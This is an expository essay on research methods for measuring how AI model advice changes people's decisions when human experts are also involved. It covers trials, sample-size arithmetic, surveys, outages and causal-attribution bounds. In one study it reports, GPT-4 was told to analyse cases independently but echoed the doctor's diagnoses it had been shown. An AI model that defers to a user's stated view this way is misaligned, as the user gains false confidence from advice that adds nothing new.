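The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. On those four, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time when they thought it came from a banker working with an AI, and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the matching rate by 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 25.

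The increase was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for less risky ones, though the 9-point increase could be due to chance. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so the evidence that risk matters is weaker than the evidence that the banker matters.

Customers who were told only about a banker followed the advice about as often as those who were also told about the AI. Both groups received the same AI-assisted advice, so this comparison isolates the effect of disclosing the AI. It doesn't measure how much the AI influenced customers through the bankers. Measuring that would have required giving some customers advice from bankers who had not seen the AI's ratings. Yang and colleagues had recorded what the bankers recommended before seeing the ratings, so the researchers could have given that advice to a fourth group.

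The researchers ran an online experiment with 100 participants to find out why customers preferred advice with a banker involved. Everyone received the same recommendations and heard that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker made the advice more emotionally appealing, rather than leading people to expect more accuracy. An AI's opinion may therefore change more decisions when an expert passes it on. Surveying clients about whether they had used AI would miss this influence, since customers in the third group would have answered no.

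### When the AI's opinion depends on the expert's

The expert can also influence the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two ways for doctors to use a customized version of GPT-4. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's diagnoses first. The others wrote their own diagnoses, then pasted them into the AI along with the case.

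The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. To check whether it had done so, the researchers compared the AI's diagnoses in 58 conversations, half from each group, with the three diagnoses a doctor had written before using the AI. The AI's list contained all three diagnoses in 48% of conversations when it had received the doctor's answer and in 3% when it had not. For the doctors' suggested next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

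The conversations came from only two of the six cases, and the researchers planned this comparison after noticing the pattern. The difference in diagnoses is still large, at about 14 of 29 conversations compared with one of 29. GPT-4 is an older model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

If a patient tells an assistant what the doctor thinks and then asks for a second opinion, the assistant may agree partly because it was told the doctor's view. The patient could become more confident even though the assistant has added little new information. Researchers therefore cannot hold the assistant's advice fixed while varying the expert's.

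Doctors still benefited from the AI despite the echo. They scored 75% using conventional resources and 82% after consulting the AI as a second opinion. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues did not test whether doctors would have improved more if the AI had worked independently.

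### When clients bring the assistant's advice to the expert

In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients in China kept diaries for four weeks about their use of AI assistants and their contact with clinicians. Of the 109 diary entries that involved a clinician, 80 also involved an assistant.

Patients used assistants before, during and after treatment. A woman with thyroid cancer asked about the advantages and risks of three operations, and wrote that the answers helped her choose her surgical plan. Other patients asked whether they needed another appointment. An assistant could therefore affect what a patient asks the doctor, how the patient interprets the answer and whether the patient goes back. If researchers record only whether someone used an assistant before the final decision, they will not be able to separate these effects.

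The diaries show how the advice can reach a doctor, but not how often it changes a decision. There was no comparison group without access to an assistant. The diarists had all used AI before, and their average age was 25. They earned $1.50 for each day they reported consulting an assistant or a clinician, which may have encouraged them to consult assistants more often.

### How experts react to clients who use AI

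An expert who learns that a client has consulted an AI may put in less effort. Spassova and Palmeira (2026) studied this possibility in *Offended by the algorithm*. Setionago (2026) describes their four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants, in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*. People with advisory experience took part in the first experiment. In the others, members of the public imagined they were advising on subjects such as travel, finance and nutrition.

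Monash University's *Revealed* describes one scenario in which participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip, which the client then booked through either another travel agent or an AI travel agent. When the client came back months later for help with a new trip, participants were less willing to spend time on it if the client had booked the earlier trip through the AI.

The adviser lost the booking in both versions, so lost business alone cannot explain the difference. Spassova and Palmeira attribute it to advisers feeling insulted by being treated as comparable to an AI. Across the four experiments, advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted an AI than with clients who had consulted another person, and they judged the AI-consulting clients less competent and less warm. The effect remained when the client had used the AI only for background information.

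In these studies, participants rated their motivation in imagined situations rather than giving advice. The comparison between AI and a human second adviser also leaves out clients who consult nobody else. But if real experts do put in less effort, the assistant could make a client's decision worse even if the client ignored all its advice.

Spassova thinks it is currently better for clients not to tell their advisers that they have consulted AI. Keeping quiet could protect the adviser's motivation, but it would also prevent the adviser from correcting the AI's mistakes.

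Experts may also change what they recommend. In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) ran four experiments in which advisers could benefit from misleading a client. Advisers gave more biased advice when they knew the client could get a second opinion. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor, and shrank when they knew it was good and easy to get.

The second adviser in these experiments was not an AI, so it is unclear how the results would apply to one. Assistants are easy to consult, which might discourage biased advice. But Spassova says advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves, and if so, they may see it as a poor check on their advice. The mere availability of a second opinion changed the advice in these experiments, so an assistant could affect clients who never use it.

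### Offsetting the AI's advice in advance

In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, how far the adviser shifts a recommendation to offset the AI's depends on how many clients consult the AI and how much they trust it. Suppose a client asks a banker how much to save each month. The model has one rule for clients who consult only the banker and another for clients who also consult an AI:

decision without AI = (first estimate + a × banker's advice) / (1 + a)

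decision with AI = (first estimate + a × banker's advice + b × AI's advice) / (1 + a + b)

Here a is how precise the client thinks the banker's advice is, relative to the client's own first estimate, and b is the same for the AI's advice. Suppose both equal 1, so the client trusts the banker's advice, the AI's advice and their own estimate equally. The client's first estimate is 100 euros, the banker also wants the client to save 100, and the AI recommends 160.

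If no client consults the AI, the banker can recommend 100. If every client consults it, the banker should recommend 40, because (100 + 40 + 160) / 3 = 100. When only some clients consult it, the banker must choose one recommendation without knowing which ones do. The table shows the recommendation that minimizes the average squared distance between clients' decisions and the banker's target.

| Clients who consult the AI | Banker recommends | Clients without AI save | Clients with AI save | Average squared error |
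|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | | 0 |
| 20% | 94 | 97 | 118 | 72 |
| 60% | 76 | 88 | 112 | 144 |
| 90% | 52 | 76 | 104 | 72 |
| 100% | 40 | | 100 | 0 |

The best recommendation at a consultation rate of 60% is 76, which is closer to 100 than to 40 even though most clients consult the AI. Lowering the recommendation by one euro moves a client without the AI by half a euro, but a client with the AI by only a third of a euro. The banker's adjustment therefore harms the first client more than it helps the second.

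The error is largest when the banker is unsure whether a client will consult the AI, because no single recommendation suits both clients who do and clients who don't. Only a few clients end up far from the target if 20% consult the AI, since the banker can mostly ignore it, or if 90% do, since the banker can offset most of its influence. In this example the error peaks at a consultation rate of 60%. The peak is always at a rate above 50%, and that rate rises as clients trust the AI more relative to the banker and themselves.

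The banker's adjustment can distort an experiment. Suppose researchers randomly give 60% of this banker's clients access to the AI, all of them use it, and the banker adjusts to that rate. Clients with the AI save 112 euros and the others save 88, so the researchers find an effect of 24 euros. But if nobody had the AI, everyone would save 100. The AI moved each client's savings by only 12 euros, and the measured effect is twice that because the banker's adjustment also changed the control group's decisions. Researchers could detect this spillover with a group of unexposed bankers, like the unexposed doctors in the Sichuan experiment.

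The banker adjusts the most when clients' trust in the AI is intermediate. If clients barely trust it, there is little to offset. If they trust it overwhelmingly, changing the recommendation hardly affects those who consult the AI and still misleads those who don't. The banker's remaining error, however, keeps growing as trust in the AI rises.

Trust may also rise because clients believe the AI knows more about their circumstances. Suppose half of a client's uncertainty about how much to save concerns personal details that the client thinks only the AI can take into account. At a consultation rate of 60%, the banker's average squared error would then rise from 144 to about 309.

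These results assume the banker can predict exactly what the AI will recommend. If the AI's recommendation varied unpredictably around 160 with a standard deviation of 30 euros, the average squared error with 60% of clients consulting the AI would rise from 144 to 204. If every client consulted the AI, it would be 100 instead of zero, because the banker can't offset the unpredictable variation.

The model also assumes clients take the banker's recommendation at face value. A client who suspected the banker had lowered it to counter the AI might mentally raise it again. Professional rules or concern for reputation could also stop a banker who believes 100 is right from recommending 76. Liu and Sinchaisri include such deterrents in an extension of the model, in which the banker adjusts less when the deterrents are stronger. Their forecasting game tested how people combine preset recommendations,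 so it provides no evidence that real experts behave like the banker in the model.

### Whether people see an expert at all

An assistant can also change a decision by leading someone to skip the expert. In the patient example, 25% of patients stop their medicine when they hear from both the doctor and the assistant, and 50% stop when they hear only from the assistant. If the assistant led 10% of patients to skip the doctor, 27.5% would stop overall. The assistant's total effect would then be 22.5 points instead of 20, with the extra 2.5 points due to patients missing the doctor's advice.

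An assistant can also lead users to consult an expert. In a study by Cao and colleagues, one participant went to hospital for an ear examination after two assistants warned her that her symptoms could be serious. Suppose that, among patients who would not otherwise have seen a doctor, the assistant sends half to one, and the doctor advises them against stopping. Then 37.5% of the whole group would stop, and the assistant's effect on the group would be 17.5 percentage points instead of 30, because it also led half of them to a doctor who disagreed with it.

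A trial that enrolls people who have already booked an appointment, as the Sichuan experiment did, will mostly miss these effects. Analysing only people who saw an expert is also a problem, because if the assistant affects who goes, the patients who had access to it are no longer comparable with those who didn't, even if access was random.

Experts also decide whether to consult other experts. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI marked the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw its results together with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded their own answers first. The radiologists also indicated, for each finding, whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion if they met the case at work.

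| Who identified the finding | Would ask a colleague: AI shown with the X-ray | Would ask a colleague: own answer recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | 11% | 6% |
| Only the AI | 2% | 1% |
| Both | 1% | 3% |

When they disagreed with the AI, radiologists who had recorded their own answers before seeing its results were less likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who saw the results immediately. The gap was wider for findings that needed immediate care. When radiologists identified one of these findings and the AI had not marked it, those who saw the AI's results immediately wanted a second opinion in 22% of answers, compared with 9% for those who answered first.

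One explanation is that people who have already committed to an answer take the AI's disagreement less seriously. Radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results. Overall, both groups wanted a second opinion on about 1% of findings, so the timing of the AI's advice may have more effect on which cases reach a colleague than on how many do.

With so few radiologists, all of these differences in second opinions could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues also had no group that worked without the AI, so their study compared times to show its advice but did not test whether using an AI makes radiologists consult their colleagues more or less often.

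## How large a trial is needed, and what can be learned without one?

To measure the assistant's influence directly, researchers would randomly decide both whether each person consults the assistant and whether they see an expert. They could then measure the rate in each of the four cells of the patient example. None of the experiments described so far did this with real experts. Such a trial would be unethical for many medical decisions, and it could require tens of thousands of people.

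### The trial that would answer the question

The trial would randomly assign patients to one of five groups: no advice, the assistant only, the doctor only, the assistant then the doctor, or the doctor then the assistant. The order matters because the second adviser can respond to the first.

Before getting any advice, half the patients in each sequence would be asked what they were inclined to do, which makes ten groups in total. Comparing the two halves would show whether being asked changes patients' decisions.

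Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested three of the four possible combinations of AI and human advice on a small but real decision. More than 400 people decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some chatted with ChatGPT first, some chatted with another participant, and some got no advice. Nobody got both kinds of advice, so the experiment cannot show whether one changes the effect of the other. Only people in the two advice groups stated a preference beforehand, so any difference from the group without advice could come from the advice or from having stated a preference.

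First preferences are still worth collecting from some participants. In the two advice groups, these preferences accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations. A trial that adjusts for such a strong predictor needs only about a third as many people to detect the same effect.

### Can researchers withhold the expert?

A patient who stops a medicine without seeing a doctor could be seriously harmed, so researchers cannot simply assign patients to the cells without a doctor. They could study imagined decisions, as Madanay and colleagues did with the CT scans, or real decisions with low stakes, such as the donation. But people may rely on an assistant differently when their health is at risk.

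Researchers could also add an expert instead of taking one away, by offering a free consultation with a pharmacist to randomly chosen people who would not otherwise see anyone. Nobody would lose care, but some people would ignore the offer. If half the people accept the offer of a pharmacist and half, independently, accept the offer of an assistant, only a quarter of those offered both will hear from both. The measured interaction then shrinks to a quarter of its true size, and the trial needs 16 times as many people as it would if everyone accepted.

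Researchers could also study patients while they wait for an appointment. They would randomize access to the assistant, ask some patients just before they see the doctor what they intend to do, and record what all the patients do afterward. The answers before the appointment approximate the cells without a doctor, but they are only intentions, and patients who are about to see a doctor may postpone deciding.

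No ethics committee should let researchers program an assistant to talk patients out of a medicine they need, so the trial would have to study choices for which both options are medically reasonable.

### How many people the trial needs

The sample sizes below give a trial 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the effect is as large as the researchers assume, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. If there is no effect, it has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. To meet both conditions, the effect must be 2.8 times its standard error, which gives:

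people per group = 2.8² × (variance in one group + variance in the other) / effect²

For a yes-or-no decision, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. In the patient example, 5% of patients stop with the doctor alone and 25% stop with both advisers. The variances are 0.0475 and 0.1875, and the effect is 0.20, so about 46 patients per group are enough.

The interaction is much harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, so errors in all four cells add up. Andrew Gelman shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that, with four equal groups, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. An interaction as large as the average effect therefore requires four times the sample. An interaction half as large requires 16 times the sample, because the effect is half the size and the standard error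 is double. An interaction twice as large requires the same sample as the average effect.

The same pattern appears in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, where halving the interaction twice raises the total sample from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* adds that the required sample size depends on the shape of the interaction. In the easy case, the doctor would cancel the assistant's influence completely, reducing the effect from 30 points to zero, so the average effect would be 15 points and the interaction 30. In our example, the doctor only weakens the influence, from 30 points to 20. The average effect is 25 points and the interaction is 10, so detecting the interaction takes 25 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

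| What the trial must detect | Total if everyone offered the assistant uses it | Total if 17.1% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's average effect (25 points among users) | 80 | 2,000 |
| Interaction with the doctor (10 points among users) | 2,000 | 51,000 |

The right-hand column uses the consultation rate from the Sichuan hospital. At that rate, the effect of the offer is 17.1% of the effect of use, so if the variance stayed the same, the sample would have to grow by a factor of 1/0.171², or about 34. In the table it grows about 25-fold because fewer patients stop overall, which lowers the variance.

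A trial large enough to detect an average effect can easily be too small to detect an interaction. The Sichuan experiment had nearly 12,000 visits in its main comparison, and its estimated effect on prescribing had a standard error of about 0.6 points. If its patients had been split into two equal groups, the effects in those groups would have had to differ by about 3.4 points, or three-quarters of the 4.6-point average effect, for the trial to have 80% power to detect the difference.

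Researchers who look for an interaction anyway may be misled by the result. Gelman considers a trial with 80% power to detect an average effect, where the interaction is half as large as that effect. The trial has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when it does, its estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

The donation experiment shows how a small trial can leave even a simple effect unclear. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the AI, compared with no advice, runs from a decrease of about £10 (a third of the average donation) to an increase of about £1.

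*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of 5%. That would increase every sample size here by about 70%.

### When the comparison group already uses AI

People in the group without the assistant may find one themselves, which also dilutes the measured effect. The required sample size depends on the difference in use between the groups. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 31% of the comparison group left the page during the task. The researchers looked for signs of AI in those participants' answers, such as emojis and bullet points, and for sudden jumps in word count. They estimated that 13% of the comparison group had used AI. The difference in use was about 70 points instead of 100, which roughly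 doubles the required sample. If use rises only from 60% to 65%, the required sample is 400 times as large as in a trial with full use in one group and none in the other.

Forbidding people to use AI creates a different problem, because some may refuse to take part or withhold the tasks they want AI for. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. The tasks on which AI would have helped most were probably missing, so METR concluded that its estimates of AI's benefit were unreliable and most likely too low. A health trial could similarly lose the patients who depend most on an assistant.

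One solution is to let everyone keep an assistant and vary what it recommends, as Greubel and colleagues did with the two investment funds. This measures the influence of the recommendation, but leaves out any effect of consulting an assistant that doesn't depend on its advice, such as making the patient feel ready to argue with the doctor.

### Rare harms

Suppose a serious harm happens to 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and using an assistant raises the number to 12. To detect that increase, a trial would need about 4.3 million people per group, even if everyone offered the assistant used it and nobody else did. If only 17.1% of those offered the assistant used it, the trial would need about 136 million per group. Across both groups, that is roughly the whole adult population of the United States.

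Only the largest AI companies reach that many people. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. A company could randomly vary a safety feature, such as a warning to see a doctor, among its existing users. It would still have to find out which users were harmed, and the model might change several times before enough harms had occurred. The trial guidelines recommend keeping the same version throughout the trial, but the results would then apply to an assistant that most people had stopped using.

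### How many people say they followed the advice

Without a randomized trial, the simplest evidence comes from surveys. EMARKETER, a market research firm, reports in *Patients’ trust AI for symptom checks more than for condition management* that 25% of US adults in an Edelman survey had acted on AI guidance about short-term medical treatments.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot had instructions to emphasize safety, whether it had instructions to give specific advice, and whether it had personal details about the participant. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and said whether they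 had followed the advice.

Among people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The rate was still 62% for the problems rated most severe. These rates cannot establish Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots have a substantial influence on behaviour, because some people might have acted the same way without the advice. If 75% of people follow the advice and 60% would have acted the same way anyway, the effect is 15 percentage points.

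The comparison group does not provide the missing figure because its chatbot gave advice about hobbies. In that group, 59.5% said they had followed the advice, compared with 75.6% for advice about personal problems. The difference of about 16 points is close to the 15 above, but it only compares how often people reported following the two kinds of advice. It does not measure how many people with a health problem would have started exercising, for example, without a chatbot suggesting it.

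Personal details increased the reported follow rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. This comparison is randomized, but the increase has two possible explanations. The chatbot may have become more persuasive, or it may have used the details to recommend things people were already likely to do. In the second case, the follow rate would rise while the marginal influence fell.

With a modest change to the design, the researchers could measure the influence directly. The chatbot would write a recommendation for every participant, and the researchers would show it to a random half. Later they would ask everyone whether they had done what it recommended. If the true rates were 75% among those shown the recommendation and 60% among the rest, about 150 people per group would be enough to detect the difference.

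### Asking people what they would have done

Researchers can also use surveys to ask people to estimate the influence themselves, as in the question about skipped visits. Raynes and Maese report that about 14 million US adults have skipped seeing a provider after using AI.

Political scientists have checked people's reports of what influenced them against experiments. Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, discuss a 2017 Alabama poll that asked voters whether sexual misconduct allegations made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Graham and Coppock think many of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. Similarly, a patient who likes an assistant might say that it changed their decision when it only agreed with them.

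Graham and Coppock propose asking two questions instead. People give their current opinion, then say what it would have been if they had not known the information. For the patient, the questions would be "Did you stop the medicine?" and "Would you have stopped if you had not consulted the assistant?"

The researchers compared both methods with randomized experiments. When people reported directly how their views had changed, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons, according to *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*. With the two-question method, this happened in 3 of 20, and in two of those three, neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The two-question method is better, but Graham and Coppock stress that it still measures people's beliefs about the effect.

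The donation experiment is further evidence that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to its influence. Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice, but their donations did not differ detectably.

### What chat logs can show

A chat log records what the assistant said and when, and how the person replied. Researchers can use it to check whether someone received particular advice, as lawyers do in harm cases. But the log does not show what the person would have done without the conversation.

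People who appear in a set of logs also differ from people who don't. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are already leaning toward stopping their medicine, that these patients are more likely to consult an assistant about it, and that the assistant has no effect on anybody. The table shows how many patients would stop.

| Patients | Consult the assistant | Of these, stop | Do not consult | Of these, stop |
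|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward stopping | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Not leaning toward stopping | 80 | 1 | 720 | 9 |
| All | 180 | 21 (12%) | 820 | 29 (3.5%) |

Patients who consulted the assistant are more than three times as likely to stop as those who didn't, although the assistant had no effect on their decisions. Someone who read the logs of the 21 patients who stopped might find encouragement to stop in every log.

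The advice in a log may also reflect the user's own views. Luettgau and colleagues warn that people shape their conversations, so the same personal trait could affect both what the chatbot recommends and whether the person follows it. When Maier and colleagues asked the AI directly how to split the £97, it gave all of it to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. They conclude that the AI adapted to the people it was talking to. If so, a log in which the advice matches the final decision may reflect the person's influence on the assistant.

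Logs are more informative when they show what the user had done or planned before the advice. A patient who writes "I stopped yesterday" did not stop because of the reply. If a patient plans to continue at the start of the conversation but plans to stop by the end, the assistant is more likely to have influenced them, though they may also have been thinking, or talking to other people, between messages.

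### Outages and bans

When an assistant becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to its users, researchers can treat this as a natural experiment and compare decisions made with and without access. This comparison does not depend on who chose to consult the assistant, as a comparison of users with non-users would.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses ChatGPT outages to study stock trading. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works. This suggests that some investors relied on ChatGPT when deciding whether to trade, but it does not show which trades they would have made or whether they made them later. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and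 2024 to study whether ChatGPT leads small investors to make the same trades as one another.

A longer interruption began in Italy on March 31, 2023, when the government banned ChatGPT over data privacy and OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a method called difference-in-differences to compare software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. If output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in the other countries, for example, the estimated effect would be a drop of 6 percentage points. The estimate is correct only if, without the ban, output in Italy would have changed as it did in the other countries.

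The studies of the ban reached different results, partly because they measured different things:

- *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian developers released less software for two business days and then recovered. Use of Tor, a tool for getting around internet blocks, rose at the same time.
- *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no consistent effect on the total output of experienced developers, and small decreases in routine work such as debugging.
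- Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that share prices of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. This reflects what investors expected, which may differ from how much the firms actually lost.

If people can get around a ban on an assistant, the ban's effect on them is a poor measure of the assistant's influence. The drop in the first two days is more useful, but it partly reflects the time they spent looking for a way around the ban.

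Short interruptions are also weak tests because people can wait for the chatbot to return. Patients in Sichuan booked their appointments an average of about 25 hours ahead. If they consulted the chatbot at an even rate over that time, a three-hour outage would block about 12% of consultations. That would shrink the 4.6-point fall in prescribing by about 0.55 points, or by less if some patients tried again later. An analyst who saw almost no change in prescriptions might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had little influence.

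An outage also leaves the effects of earlier use in place. A patient who has consulted an assistant for a year may have learned to distrust a medicine, stopped seeing a doctor, or forgotten how to find reliable information elsewhere, and losing the assistant for three hours does not reverse those changes. Researchers can use an outage to measure what happens when regular users briefly lose the assistant, but they would need a long-term study to estimate how those users' decisions would differ if they had never had it.

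Staggered launches can provide longer comparisons. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this gap to estimate the effect of access and found that the tool changed how petitions were written but did not make them more successful. If a company introduced AI health advice country by country, researchers could compare prescriptions or doctor visits in the same way.

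### How strong would a hidden bias have to be?

When there is no outage or launch to study, researchers often have just a correlation between using AI and some outcome. They can adjust only for the differences between users and non-users that they have measured, such as age. They can then use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the whole correlation.

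*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people, 10.3% of whom used generative AI every day. Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Loneliness might explain this, if lonely people are more likely both to use AI every day and to be depressed.

Suppose loneliness is r times as common among daily users as among others, and also multiplies the risk of depression by r. It can then create an apparent risk ratio of at most r²/(2r − 1), even if AI has no effect. If the 30% increase in odds is treated as a 30% increase in risk, r must be at least:

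1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3) = 1.92

Epidemiologists call this number, 1.92, the E-value. A hidden factor that is almost twice as common among daily users, and almost doubles the risk of depression, could explain the whole result. If the factor were more strongly linked to depression, a weaker link with AI use would be enough. Earlier depression, for instance, could easily more than double the risk of being depressed now. The E-value is somewhat lower if depression is common in the sample, because a 30% increase in odds is then a smaller increase in risk.

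An E-value does not show whether such a factor exists. In the chat-log example, patients who consulted the assistant were 3.3 times as likely to stop. This gives a high E-value of about 6, yet the patients' initial leaning toward stopping explains the entire difference. That leaning is 4.6 times as common among those who consulted the assistant, and it makes stopping 16 times as likely. A hidden bias of that size is plausible when people consult an assistant about something they are already considering.

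## Can responsibility for a single decision be divided among advisers?

Researchers can use a trial to estimate how often an assistant's advice changes decisions. When a patient stops a medicine and is harmed, people want to know whether the advice changed that particular decision. Dawid and Musio argue in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) that the two questions need different methods. Their example is a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court ruled for Pfizer. It was willing to consider the first point only for the highest dose, and it found the second unproven for the two women chosen as test cases.

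A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor needs to know how likely she is to develop diabetes with the drug and without it, and researchers can estimate both. A woman who took the drug and now has diabetes wants to know whether she would have avoided it without the drug, which nobody can observe.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

The probability of necessity is the probability that a decision that followed the advice would not have occurred without it. In the invented example, 25 of every 100 patients stop their medicine when the assistant urges it and the doctor objects, and 5 of every 100 stop when they hear only from the doctor. These rates alone don't establish exactly how many of the 25 stopped because of the assistant. If the number were 20, the difference between the two rates, the probability of necessity would be 20/25, or 0.80.

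That conclusion assumes that the advice never makes a patient continue who would otherwise have stopped. Suppose instead that the five patients who would have stopped anyway dislike being told what to do by a machine, and continue the medicine when the assistant tells them to stop. Then all 25 patients who stop with the advice would have continued without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. In both cases, 5% of patients stop without the advice and 25% stop with it, so the trial could not distinguish the two cases, however many patients took part.

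Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, calculated how far the answer can vary. Let p1 be the chance of the outcome with the advice and p0 the chance without it. If chance alone determined who got the advice, the limits are:

(p1 − p0)/p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p0)/p1

A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. The upper limit exists because the advice can be necessary only for people who would have continued without it, and they make up 1 − p0 of the group. Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow these limits without more data or assumptions.

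The table applies them to the patient. Its last row adds a new case, in which the doctor also favors stopping.

| Doctor's advice | Stop without the assistant | Stop with the assistant | Average effect | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against stopping | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 0.80 to 1 |
| None | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 0.60 to 1 |
| In favor of stopping | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 to 0.53 |

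The assistant changes fewer decisions when the doctor objects than when there is no doctor. But if a patient stops against the doctor's advice, the case that the assistant was necessary is stronger, because so few patients would have defied the doctor without it. The lower limit on the probability that the assistant was necessary depends on the ratio of the stopping rates with and without it, rather than the difference between them. The limit equals 1 − 1/ratio. The ratio is 5 when the doctor objects and 2.5 when there is no doctor, so the limits are 80% and 60%.

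When the doctor agrees with the assistant, the ratio is only 1.25. Most of these patients would have stopped on the doctor's word, so it is hard to establish that the assistant was necessary for any one of them. The range from 0.20 to 0.53 includes one half, so even with perfect data on the averages, nobody could determine whether a given patient would more likely than not have continued without the assistant.

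The assistant's advice is the same in all three rows. Rothman and Greenland (2005) make the general point in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that a cause's strength depends on how common its partner causes are. An expert witness would greatly overstate the evidence by taking the 0.80 from a trial in which doctors objected and applying it to a patient whose doctor had agreed.

### What can narrow the range

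If the advice never deters anyone from stopping, the lower limit is the exact answer. Epidemiologists often make this assumption about harmful exposures and call it "no prevention". The assumption is easier to accept for a poison than for advice, because some people do the opposite of what they are told.

Suppose instead that all patients are alike, each with a 5% chance of stopping without the assistant and a 25% chance with it, and that each patient's outcomes with and without the advice are independent. A patient who stopped after getting the advice would then have had a 95% chance of continuing without it, so the probability of necessity is 0.95. Dawid and Musio describe a general version of this model. The trial cannot show whether 0.80, 0.95 or 1 is correct, so an expert who presents one of them as the answer has added an assumption to the data.

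Information about the patient can help more. In the earlier example with side effects, 45% of patients with severe side effects stop when the assistant urges it and 25% stop when it doesn't, compared with 20% and 0% of patients with mild side effects. If the patient who stopped had mild side effects, the probability of necessity is exactly 1, because no such patient stops without the assistant's urging. If the side effects were severe, the lower limit falls to 0.44. Averaging over the 25 patients who stop gives 0.80 again, so that figure describes a patient about whom we know only that they stopped.

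Researchers can use evidence from a chat log in the same way. If the patient wrote, before receiving the advice, that they planned to continue, researchers could compare them with trial participants who had said the same. The quality of the comparison depends on how closely those participants resemble the patient, and the more researchers know about the patient, the fewer close matches they will find.

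All these figures treat the trial's rates as exact. A trial with about 46 patients per group is large enough to detect the 20-point effect, but if it found rates of about 5% and 25%, the 95% interval for the lower limit of 0.80 would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) deals with this second kind of uncertainty, which does shrink as the trial grows.

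It may also be unclear whether the patient saw the advice, for instance because they deleted the conversation. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) handles this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the person was exposed, given that the outcome occurred. If there is a 70% chance that a patient who stopped had seen the advice, the range for the probability of causation falls from 0.80 to 1 down to 0.56 to 0.70.

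### When patients choose to ask

The limits above do not apply to patients who chose to consult the assistant, since they may already have been inclined to stop. Tian and Pearl show that in this situation neither a trial nor data on people who chose for themselves places limits on the probability of necessity on its own, but combining the two often does.

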